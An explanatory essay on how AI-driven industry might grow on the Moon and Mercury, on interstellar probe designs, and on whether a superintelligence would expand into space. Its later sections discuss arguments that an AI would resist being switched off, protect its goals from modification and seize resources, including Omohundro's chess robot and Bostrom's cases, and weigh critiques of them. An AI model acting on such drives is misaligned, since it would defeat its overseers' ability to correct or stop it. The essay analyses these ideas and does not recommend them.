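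Present silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder designs a thin plastic solar film to unroll on the ground, with a life of one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories and the delays in moving materials between them, energy production could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

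This is the only public example of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI that Epoch AI could think of, and it is a useful check on the Mercury model. By the same measure, a collector in the swarm would pay back its energy in under three days, mainly because the sunlight is constant and about 45 times as strong as the average at a sunny site on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year turnaround slows the swarm down and is very cautious compared with the delays of days that Binder considers, but they are generous in leaving out the resources needed to build factories.

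Binder's design would not work on the Moon without changes, because its plastic is made of carbon, which he expects to come mostly from fossil fuels, and its batteries take oxygen from the air. He also warns that vehicles, robots and silicon chips might hold back growth more than energy does. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, base their estimates of robot production on how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can provide. The forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

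Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose work had been automated could switch to the remaining tasks. This is convincing for Earth but fails on Mercury, where there would be nobody to do those tasks. The Moon is an easier place to start because a radio signal gets there in little over a second, so people on Earth could take control when a robot got stuck.

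David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, has calculated how industry on the Moon would grow if it doubled every year. According to the Ukrainian financial site Minfin's *Нова селенавтика*, he found that by about 2064 a small base founded in 2030 would have as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, and by 2098 the Sun's whole output. These dates imply a starting power of about 1.4 megawatts. Musk replied that growth would be much faster until industry reached physical limits. But Holz assumes the yearly doubling, and the estimates that might support it come from an economy that already has mines, chip factories and an atmosphere.

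### The hardware in late 2026

Launching the first machines from Earth already costs much less than it once would have. NASA estimates that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket carries cargo to orbit for about $2,700 a kilogram, compared with a historical average of $18,500. With Starship, SpaceX aims to cut the historical average by at least 99 per cent, to $185 or less. Starship should carry 100 tonnes, and SpaceX spent $3 billion developing it in 2025, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets* (2026).

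Starship was still in testing in August 2026, when Kovac reported two recent successful flights. On the latest, it released 20 communications satellites, and a fire broke out briefly after splashdown. Launching the 10 million tons a year that Musk forecast would take about 270 full flights a day.

SpaceX also wants to put data centres in orbit. It applied to launch a million satellites for AI computing and, as Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* reports, called this a first step towards a civilisation that uses the whole output of its star. But Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that the company's filing for its sale of shares warned investors that orbital computing and industry on the Moon are at an early stage, depend on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial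 viability". The warning describes the technology accurately, but it is not evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail, because American law requires companies to disclose such risks and doing so protects them from lawsuits.

For now SpaceX is spending heavily on data centres on the ground. *SpaceX může na AI potřebovat bilion dolarů* (2026), an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the company had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and hoped to reach about 13 gigawatts in 2027. Its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $48.1 billion. The investor Bill Ackman has estimated that Musk's plans could require borrowing up to a trillion dollars.

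The plans for the Moon come closest to the industry that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine. SpaceX intends to build factories there that would make AI satellites from lunar materials and launch them with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track used instead of a rocket (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). Launching from the Moon is easier than from Earth because there is practically no air in the way and escape velocity is 2.38 kilometres per second rather than 11.2, which takes about one twenty-second of the energy per kilogram. Musk expects robots to do most of the work and told investors it would happen "faster than you think", though Kovac notes that Musk's timelines don't always hold up.

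NASA's schedule gives a better idea of the starting point, which is a Moon base that depends on Earth and is not planned to copy itself. In November 2026 NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon over the next decade. Robots will first survey the area around the south pole. Osmonbekov reports that NASA plans to install power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, then focus on making the base fit for astronauts.

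SpaceX's factories would not be self-sufficient either, because the company plans to ship the chips from Earth. This makes sense for a first factory, since chips are light and very hard to make, but the lunar industry would still depend on Earth for one of the products that Binder thinks might limit growth.

SpaceX's prospectus links a lunar presence to "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", as quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. On 31 October Musk wrote that a mass driver on the Moon could launch enough satellites to add a petawatt, or a thousand terawatts, of computing a year, according to The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute*. A petawatt is nearly 600,000 times the capacity SpaceX had in September. Even with solar panels as light as Binder's film, at 100 grams per square metre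 and 25 per cent efficiency, each year's panels alone would weigh about 290 million tonnes, some 40,000 times as much as everything SpaceX launched from 2023 to early 2026.

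## Whether probes could reach other stars and galaxies

An industry that captured most of the Sun's light would have ample power to send machines to other stars. Keeping them working on the way would be harder, and stopping them at their destination would be hardest. The most complete design, by Armstrong and Sandberg, sends probes straight to every reachable galaxy. A probe that arrives safely builds a new industry, which then sends slower craft to the surrounding stars.

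### Getting up to speed and stopping

A rocket that carries fuel for a long journey burns much of it just to move the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg propose accelerating the probe with electromagnetic guns, lasers or particle beams near the Sun, so that it would carry fuel only for braking. There is no launcher at the destination to slow it down, and without braking it would pass straight through its target galaxy.

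They distinguish the replicator, which copies itself on arrival, from the whole probe, which also includes the braking rocket. The relativistic rocket equation connects their masses:

$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Δv is the speed that the probe must lose, m₀ is its mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards. I_sp is in effect the speed of the exhaust, which for nuclear fission is about 4 per cent of light speed. Stopping from half light speed therefore requires

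$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.5)}{0.0397}\right) \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

A 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, rounded up to 35. If the probe also had to carry fuel for speeding up, it would need a mass of 32 million tonnes, about a trillion times that of the replicator.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
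|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Faster probes reach more galaxies but need better fuel to stop. Slowing a 30-gram probe from 99 per cent of light speed with fission would take 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg of fuel, more than the mass of Jupiter.

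For the most distant galaxies there is a way to do without a braking rocket. The expansion of space gradually takes away a probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it, so a 1 kg probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed could eventually drift into a very distant one. (The preprint gives this probe's kinetic energy as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules. The correct figure is 5.47 × 10¹⁷, and the preprint's total for all such probes agrees with it.)

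If an electromagnetic gun accelerates its load at a constant rate *a*, it needs a track of length (γ − 1)c²/*a*, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), v is the launch speed and c is the speed of light. At 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the track would be 35 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light. To reach 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would be 1.4 billion kilometres long, nearly the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Lasers and particle beams need no track, but they spread out with distance.

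### Crossing the dust

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kg, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits with 800,000 joules. Armstrong and Sandberg compare this to a grenade blast and assume that a probe could survive and repair any smaller impact. For one probe to get through on average, the number launched has to be

$$R = \exp(d\,A\,\rho)$$

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. They take the greatest distance, 4.09 gigaparsecs or about 13 billion light years, with a front of one square centimetre and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre. They calculate an R of 30.7 (the rounded inputs give about 34) and so send 40 probes to each galaxy. In one place the preprint gives the distance in megaparsecs. This is a slip, since a distance a thousand times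 shorter would make R almost exactly 1.

If each probe has one chance in 30.7 of reaching the most distant galaxies, the chance that at least one of forty arrives is about 73 per cent, not the certainty the preprint suggests. Raising it to 99 per cent would take about 140 probes, which the launcher could easily send.

A mistake about the dust itself would matter far more, because ρ is in the exponent. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the most distant galaxies would need over 700 trillion probes each. But by Armstrong and Sandberg's formula, a galaxy 100 million light years away would still need only 1.3 probes on average, so denser dust would shrink the reachable region without eliminating it. This result is less pessimistic than their statement that even leaving our own small group of galaxies would become "problematic" in this case.

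A wider probe would hit more dust, just as it would if the dust were denser. A 5 kg probe as dense as water, with a cross-section of one square centimetre, would be 50 metres long and would have to unfold into a working rocket after its journey. A 35-tonne rod of solid uranium with the same cross-section would be 18 kilometres long. Slower probes can be wider because fewer grains are heavy enough to destroy them.

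Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg accept that launching directly from the Sun may not work. They suggest staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. The first machines would have to travel there more slowly and build another launcher, which would add little time on a cosmic scale but would complicate the plan.

For shorter trips within the galaxy, the best figures come from *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016). They calculate that at 20 per cent of light speed, dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a craft's front surface on the way to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. A single grain of about 15 micrometres could destroy a one-gram craft. They find the chance of hitting one negligible, because their dust model contains hardly any grains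 larger than a third of a micrometre, but they also call the mix of grain sizes along that route very uncertain. In the dense clouds of the galaxy's arms, dust can be a thousand or more times thicker, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020).

Nobody can test a shield against such impacts yet. According to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), by the physicist Philip Lubin, no accelerator can bring dust grains to these speeds. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, there is also no theory of what happens when the grains hit, and a fast ship might need a thick, heavy bulge of solid material in front.

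### Six hours of sunlight

The six hours in the title *Eternity in six hours* are the launch time for fusion. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, and each needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and the launcher passes on half of that, leaving a sixth:

$$\frac{1.37 \times 10^{30}\ \text{J}}{\tfrac{1}{6} \times 3.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{W}} \approx 21{,}600\ \text{seconds} = 6\ \text{hours}$$

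Six hours is the time needed to collect the energy. Launching all the probes in that time would mean firing about 70,000 a second, each weighing 15 tonnes. But the launches don't need to happen that fast, and a civilisation that used a thousandth of its power on the project would finish in about eight months.

The launch time depends far more on the replicator's mass, because the whole probe's mass rises in proportion to it. A 500-tonne replicator like Freitas's is about 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one. Using the heavier replicator raises the launch time from half an hour to nine centuries for fission, and from six hours to 11,400 years for fusion. Armstrong and Sandberg reasonably call these times insignificant on a cosmic scale, but a political project lasting 11,400 years would be longer than recorded history.

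The supply of uranium fuel would limit the number of fission probes before the supply of energy did. Mercury contains an estimated 3 × 10¹⁵ kg of uranium. Probes carrying 500-tonne replicators would need some 40,000 times as much, and even probes carrying replicators of about 13 kg would use up the planet's whole supply. The fission design therefore requires very light replicators, uranium from elsewhere, or far fewer target galaxies.

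### Weak points in the design

Armstrong and Sandberg base their untested 30-gram replicator on examples from nature, such as a one-gram acorn. They imagine something like a centipede with roots, which would land on an asteroid, spread small solar collectors and extract what it needed. They estimate that its instructions would fit into a few grams.

The acorn shows that a small object can hold the plan for a large one. But an acorn grows in soil, air and water and only has to build a tree, while the replicator would start on bare rock and eventually have to make computer chips, mines and a launcher. Ellery proposes a much larger system, a lunar industry with nuclear reactors.

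Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of their design. They assume that the fission rocket releases 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available in its uranium, and say that current reactor designs could exceed 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, a 30-gram replicator would need a probe of about 3,500 tonnes, a hundred times heavier than at 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would need one of about 32 trillion tonnes.

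With an ordinary reactor, the fission probe would also become too small to sustain a chain reaction before it finished braking. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kg to sustain one, and when the probe had burned down to 50 kg, it would still be moving at 29 per cent of light speed. A reflector around the fuel would lower this minimum but add weight, and the reactor still could not keep working until only 30 grams were left.

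Some of the fuel would also decay on the way. The fusion figures assume a mixture of deuterium and tritium, and half of any tritium decays in about 12 years. Deuterium and helium-3 are stable and would release about as much energy, but they are harder to fuse. Uranium-235 loses half its atoms in about 700 million years, so it would last long enough to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. On a flight of a billion light years at half light speed, over 80 per cent of it would decay. About 98 per cent of the 116 million galaxies in the fission row of the table are more than a billion light years away, so a probe to those would need a longer-lived fuel such as thorium, which a reactor must first convert into fissile fuel. An antimatter probe would have to keep more than two kilograms of antimatter from touching any matter for the whole flight.

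The replicator must also survive the trip. At half light speed, reaching Andromeda would take about 5 million years, or 4.3 million by the probe's own clock. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have been flying for just under 50 years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert between stars, they can probably stay inert between galaxies too. But they also assume that the probe repairs dust damage, which a completely inert machine could not do. The probe would have to become active from time to time, and its repair system would have to last the whole trip.

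They leave out several ways of braking that would need less fuel. A magnetic sail, for example, would push against the magnetic field of the target galaxy. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (Gould, 2022) proposes using black holes for both launch and braking. Spacecraft already gain speed by swinging past planets. A craft that swung past a small black hole orbiting the giant one at the centre of the Milky Way could leave at about 10 per cent of light speed, and a similar encounter in Andromeda would stop it. The strength of steel limits the speed, because the black hole pulls harder on the near side of the craft than on the far side.

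The craft would have to pass within about a kilometre of its planned path around a black hole, which gives off no light. Earth could not guide it from tens of thousands of light years away. Gould shows that the craft could map the black hole's orbit itself during its two-week final approach by observing how the hole's gravity bends the light of background stars. The flyby would save the braking fuel, but the journey to Andromeda would take 25 million years.

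### Slower probes to nearer stars

The difficulties are much smaller for nearby stars. At 1 per cent of light speed, a fission rocket needs only about 1.3 tonnes at the start of braking for each tonne it delivers, so even a 500-tonne replicator would need a probe of about 640 tonnes. At 10 per cent of light speed, the probe would need to be about 6,300 tonnes, which is still modest for an industry that could build a Dyson swarm. Dust impacts also have about 400 times less energy at 1 per cent of light speed than at 20 per cent.

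*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a plan for exploring the galaxy with probes that build copies of themselves. The first probes travel at about 1% of the speed of light to between 10 and 100 of the nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, and arrive after 400 to 2,000 years. They build more probes there, which travel on to stars up to 100 light years away. If each later journey covers 100 light years and each stop takes 1,000 years, the frontier moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' speed and would cross 100,000 light years, about the width of the Milky Way, in 11 million years.

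This plan still needs replicators that work without human help and machines that last for centuries, but not a 30-gram replicator, near-perfect fission or a particular density of intergalactic dust. So if machines could build a self-sustaining industry on the Moon or Mercury, they could probably spread through the galaxy. The case for reaching other galaxies is plausible, but it depends on several further assumptions that nobody has tested.

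### What people have tried to build

Breakthrough Starshot is the best-known attempt to design a real interstellar mission. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million for early research, much of it based on Lubin's roadmap. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, lasers on Earth with a combined power of 100 billion watts would push a sail four metres wide for about ten minutes. The sail would carry a tiny computer chip to Alpha Centauri at 20 per cent of light speed, in a little over 20 years.

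Starshot would leave its launcher behind, as Armstrong and Sandberg recommend, but its probe would fly past the star without braking or copying itself. It would take pictures and try to send them back. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe would need about 260 million times as much kinetic energy as a one-gram Starshot craft.

Even this smaller task proved very hard. Kelvin Long, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that the price of laser power would have to fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents. That would cut the cost of 100 billion watts from $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. Centauri Dreams' *Reflections on Breakthrough Starshot* (2023) describes a later version with twice the power and about 707 million laser tiles spread over three kilometres. The lasers would have to adjust millions of times a second to correct for air turbulence. The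 probe would also need to send a signal across four light years with equipment weighing about as much as a pen cap.

The project has been on hold since 2024, when its backers paused it to restructure, according to Benford (2026) in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*. Universe Today's *Laser-Swarm Science at the Proxima Centauri System* instead calls it defunct. Benford, who led the project's sail team, says the first phase achieved its aim of finding credible solutions to the main problems. But he places the results at technology readiness level 2 out of 9, which means that researchers have worked out a concept but not yet proved it by experiment. He estimates that the project cost $25 million, while Lubin puts the spending at about $4.5 million. Both figures are far below the original pledge. Lubin expects a working starship to take another 30 to 50 years of very hard work.

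*Скорость света на 20%* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a prototype sail from three American universities, made of molybdenum disulphide between layers of aluminium oxide. It weighs under a gram per square metre, reflects over half of the laser light and absorbs less than 4 per cent. Absorption near that limit would be much too high for Starshot. A four-metre sail that absorbed 4 per cent of a 100-billion-watt beam would have to reach about 7,000°C to radiate the heat away. To stay below 1,200°C, it could absorb only about one part in 15,000 of the light.

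In December 2025, engineers from Cornell University released small sails with chip-sized satellites from the International Space Station. According to Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, they were the first spacecraft that small to send complete data packets to the ground. The flights tested how the sails unfold, but no laser pushed them. Space Daily's *The nearest star system sits 4.2 light-years away* (2026) notes that a complete interstellar laser-sail mission still depends on a laser, a sail and a communications system that nobody has built.

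### If living people have to travel

A self-sufficient ship with a crew would weigh thousands of tonnes, far more than a probe. Using fission to stop even 1,000 tonnes from half the speed of light would require a launch mass of about a billion tonnes. Stopping the same mass from 10 per cent of light speed would require a more reasonable 12,500 tonnes or so, but coasting to the nearest star would then take about 42 years.

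People also couldn't survive the acceleration used to launch a chip. At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, reaching 10 per cent of light speed takes about 35 days and 46 billion kilometres, ten times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A fixed track of that length seems impractical, so the ship would need either a beam that stayed focused over the whole distance or its own fuel to accelerate. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions worked examples by Kevin Parkin, Starshot's system modeller, in which people travel in sailcraft over 100 metres across. He places these voyages in future centuries.

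The gas ahead of a fast ship hits it as radiation, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* concludes that no such flight is possible without shielding for the crew and electronics, whatever the engine. The ship also has to slow down at the end, so every extra tonne of shielding, living space or supplies increases the fuel needed for braking as well as for acceleration. Life support would have to run for decades with no chance of rescue, and on slower ships most of the travellers would be born on the way.

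Sending digital data instead of living people avoids most of these problems. Gould's 50-million-year estimate for settling Andromeda assumes that machines can use such data to reconstruct people, altered humans or androids after arrival. The data would add only a few grams to a probe's weight, but none of these designs addresses how to grow and raise a human child with no human adults present.

### What more intelligence could change

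The nonprofit Fermi Explorer Mission plans to launch a small spacecraft towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, an AI-assisted research system found the route, on which the craft dives repeatedly towards the Sun to collect more solar power for its electric engine. The route combines known techniques in a new way. The craft would travel at only about 24 kilometres per second and take between 73,000 and 80,000 years to arrive.

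A superintelligence could do much more of this kind of work. It might design a lighter replicator, a sail that absorbs almost no light, a better way to brake, or electronics that repair themselves. Today's estimates are least reliable for these parts of the problem, including the 30-gram replicator on which the quick launch times depend.

No design can make a probe outrun light, stop tritium from decaying or get more energy from a kilogram of fuel than physics allows. An AI would have to measure the dust in space, perhaps by sending cheap test craft ahead. Even a very intelligent AI would struggle to predict faults that appear only after a million years, because engineers can speed up some kinds of wear in a laboratory but cannot be sure they have thought of every kind. The safest response would be to send several different designs, with the first probes going only to stars close enough for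 a report to return within a few decades.

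## Whether a superintelligent AI would expand, and for whom

An AI able to build interstellar probes would still need a reason to send them. People have crossed oceans for trade, land, faith and glory, and an AI might have none of those motives. The main argument that it would expand anyway is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Acquiring them would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it serves its final goals.

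### Why very different goals might lead to the same place

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early and influential version of the argument. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to acquire more computers. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. He also expects most systems to protect their goals from modification.

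In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the argument to space. If one successful self-replicating probe can start a chain that settles a large part of the universe, an AI could gain all those resources for the effort of building one probe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each extra star added very little. He argued that even an AI whose final goals concern only a small volume of space, such as its home planet, could use distant matter to build computers that work out how to improve the planet, and to build better defences around it. Additional resources would bring smaller benefits as the AI gained more, but they would also take less effort to acquire.

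Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an even narrower example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed. This takes almost no material, but if the button has to stay pressed for as long as possible, the AI has to guard against asteroids, the ageing of the Sun and anyone who might release it.

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio disagree, arguing in a passage quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that natural selection will not shape posthuman evolution, which therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". This is a good reply to the view that machines will inherit an animal urge to spread, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no such urge and acquires computers because they help it win. Selection might also return in another form, because if many AIs existed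 and only a few expanded, those few would eventually hold most of the territory.

### An agent and a region it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work as a poster for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. Their model makes these assumptions:

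- The universe consists of separate regions. What happens in one region depends only on its own state and on what the agent does there.
- The agent has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce more.
- The agent scores the state of each region separately and adds up the scores.
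- It knows how every region works and always carries out the plan with the highest total.

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. The main result is that the agent will not leave such a region alone if exploiting it yields more resources than it uses up and the agent can raise its score elsewhere with the surplus. Exploiting the region and using the surplus this way would improve any plan that leaves the region untouched, so no such plan can be the best.

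Suppose an agent values only the digits of pi that it computes. It starts with 10 units of energy and needs one unit per digit. It can use 4 units to build machinery that strips a nearby meadow and yields 50 units. It can compute 10 digits if it leaves the meadow alone, or 10 − 4 + 50 = 56 if it strips it. It would not mine a desert if doing so took 8 units and yielded 5. The table shows how the choice changes with the goal.

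| What the agent values | Score if it spares the meadow | Score if it strips the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 10 | 56 |
| Digits, but none beyond the tenth | 10 | 10 |
| Digits, plus 30 for an intact meadow | 40 | 56 |
| Digits, plus 50 for an intact meadow | 60 | 56 |

An agent can thus care about the meadow and still destroy it. Stripping the meadow would gain the agent 46 digits, so the meadow is safe only if the agent values it more than those digits.

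The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. An agent that adds up scores and always wants a higher total already has a use for more energy. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such agents. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad places the theorem among several attempts to formalize the idea of power-seeking AI and argues that the leading theorems face serious difficulties.

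The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices a rational agent would then tend to favour. He finds a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve its existing desires, and to keep more choices open for later. He doesn't find a general tendency to acquire resources, although resources often do keep choices open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may predict little, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI that could settle other galaxies unopposed would be close to that case, so the argument from usefulness is probably stronger for a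 superintelligence than for an ordinary software agent.

### Goals that would not lead to the stars

The second row of the table is the simplest exception. An agent that wants ten digits and already has enough energy to produce them gains nothing from the meadow. Many human requests are like this, such as a cure for a disease or a bridge over a river.

Bostrom doubts that a ceiling on the goal is enough to stop an AI from expanding. Suppose an AI must make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so if it tries to maximise the probability of success, it can always use more sensors and computers to check. A second limit would prevent this, either on how much certainty is worth having or on the resources the AI may use to get it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible, which would restrain an AI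 directly. But designers would have to choose such a goal deliberately, and a customer who wanted more output would have a reason to loosen it.

A deadline also limits how far an AI would go. If its goal concerns only the next 30 years, nothing more than 15 light years away can be of use, because a probe could not get there and send anything back in time. With a deadline of one year, even most of the solar system is practically out of range. But a deadline does not protect nearby resources, such as data centres and power stations on Earth.

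Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose an AI values each year 1 per cent less than the year before. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed takes about 42 years to reach the nearest star, so whatever it builds there is worth about two-thirds as much as the same thing built now. At 10 per cent a year it would be worth about 1 per cent as much. Steady discounting eventually overwhelms any prize. The Milky Way gives off roughly 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, yet at 1 per cent a year that advantage disappears if the AI must wait more than

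$$\frac{\ln(10^{11})}{-\ln(0.99)} \approx 2{,}500\ \text{years}$$

and crossing the galaxy takes at least 100,000. Such an AI might dismantle Mercury at once and never send anything to Andromeda. Its impatience would be bad news for people living on the nearest convenient pile of raw material.

An AI might also hold back because it fears its own copies. A probe that can build an industry around another star can build weapons there, and its goals might change because of damage, copying errors or something unexpected it learned. *The Fermi Paradox* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that a civilisation that prizes continuity, predictability and control would have strong reasons to limit how far it spreads. The same would be true of a single AI. An AI that could not prove that its successors would keep its goals would face the problem that AI developers face now, made harder because the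 successors would be light years away.

How much this fear would restrain a superintelligence depends on how well it could check its copies. Software can be copied far more exactly than a culture, but a probe coping with an unknown planet must be able to learn, and its goals might change as it learns. Even then, an AI might send copies if it feared rivals from elsewhere more than it feared its own copies.

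Finally, a system might act only on instruction. It would have no aim of its own that more stars could serve, and it would stop when it had finished the job. But some instructions are very broad. A system told to make its owner as rich and secure as possible, forever, has an unlimited goal. Whoever gives the orders therefore decides whether a system that acts only on instruction expands.

### Whether expansion would be a waste

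One view is that a truly rational mind would not expand through the galaxy, even though resources are useful. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov defended this view in May 2026 in Troitsky Variant, a Russian science newspaper. According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov expects civilisations to hand more of their major decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for people to manage. He argues that rational AI advisers would reject galactic expansion if the motives for it are mainly prestige and romance. Popov offers this as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens.

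Popov's claim is plausible for flags and crewed voyages. It is weaker as an account of AI in general, because rationality doesn't determine what an agent wants. An AI that wanted only to compute digits of pi would have no interest in prestige, but it would have a strong reason to expand into space for more resources.

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts the point about prestige but thinks a rational civilisation would still send small, quiet probes as backups. They could carry scientific records, genomes and instruments, and some could repair themselves or build a few more from local material. He imagines a 10 kg probe at 1 per cent of light speed, with a kinetic energy of

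$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

which is about what falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours of full sunlight. One probe for each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, launched over 10,000 years, means one launch a year. The whole fleet would weigh 100 tonnes, a single load for Starship. (These figures leave out braking. With any existing engine, the fuel needed to stop from this speed would vastly outweigh the probe.)

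He then gives a condition for sending backups. Let p be the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, V the value of the civilisation's survival and knowledge, and c the cost of the programme. Backups are rational if

$$pV > c$$

If c is as tiny as he estimates, almost any civilisation that cares about its future should satisfy this condition. Ivliev gives the same answer to the suggestion that advanced minds would stay at home and devote everything to dense, efficient computing. They could use nearly all their resources that way and still set aside a little for insurance against a disaster that destroys their only computing centre.

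The condition leaves out two things that matter. A backup might not work, and it might become a danger itself. If q is the share of the risk that the probes would remove and r the chance that the probes themselves cause a catastrophe of the same size, the condition becomes

$$pqV > c + rV$$

When c is negligible, the condition reduces to pq > r, so a probe's low price is not enough to justify sending it. If p is 10 per cent and the probes would remove half of that risk, they are worth sending only if r, the chance that they cause a catastrophe, is below 5 per cent. An AI that feared its own copies might put r higher.

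Ivliev answers that replication can be bounded, with local audits and an order to shut down if something goes wrong. He describes a population in which each successful probe builds two or three more, reaching between a million and a billion probes in a few million years. He calls this bounded growth, but a population that multiplies at every step grows exponentially until something stops it. A shutdown order sent to a probe 100 light years away would also take a century to arrive. A probe able to restore a civilisation by itself could also found a rival one. An archive that cannot copy itself would be much safer, but it would be a poor backup, since somebody else would have to find it and rebuild the civilisation.

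Ivliev's argument is mainly about many civilisations over billions of years. He needs only some of them to send probes, which is a much weaker claim than saying that any particular AI would. Someone hoping to use the cosmic endowment would hardly count this as expansion, because a civilisation could send his 100 tonnes of archives and leave practically every star untouched. Popov would have little reason to object to that.

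### How each kind of AI could fail

An obedient AI might never expand into space because no one asks it to. The people in charge could use it to cure diseases, manage the economy and win elections, none of which requires travelling to another star. If they always put such goals first, expansion would never happen, even if no one decided against it. They might also have a reason to keep others on Earth, since an independent industry in space could threaten their power.

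An obedient superintelligence would claim the asteroids for a company, a government or one very rich person if asked, so its obedience doesn't determine who benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against treating AI alignment as the only thing that matters, partly because whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to take over. It recommends starting work on a legal framework for property in space before an aligned superintelligence exists to advise on one.

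A cautious AI might wait for ever, though not merely because it weighed the risks carefully. Suppose an expansion launched after one year of study has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that the risk halves each time the total period of study doubles. After t years the risk is 0.5/t. Waiting costs about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year, so the total loss is smallest when

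$$t = \sqrt{0.5 \times 5 \times 10^9} = 50{,}000\ \text{years}$$

By then the risk and the loss from the delay are each about one in 100,000. An agent that weighed them carefully would therefore wait longer than human history so far before expanding.

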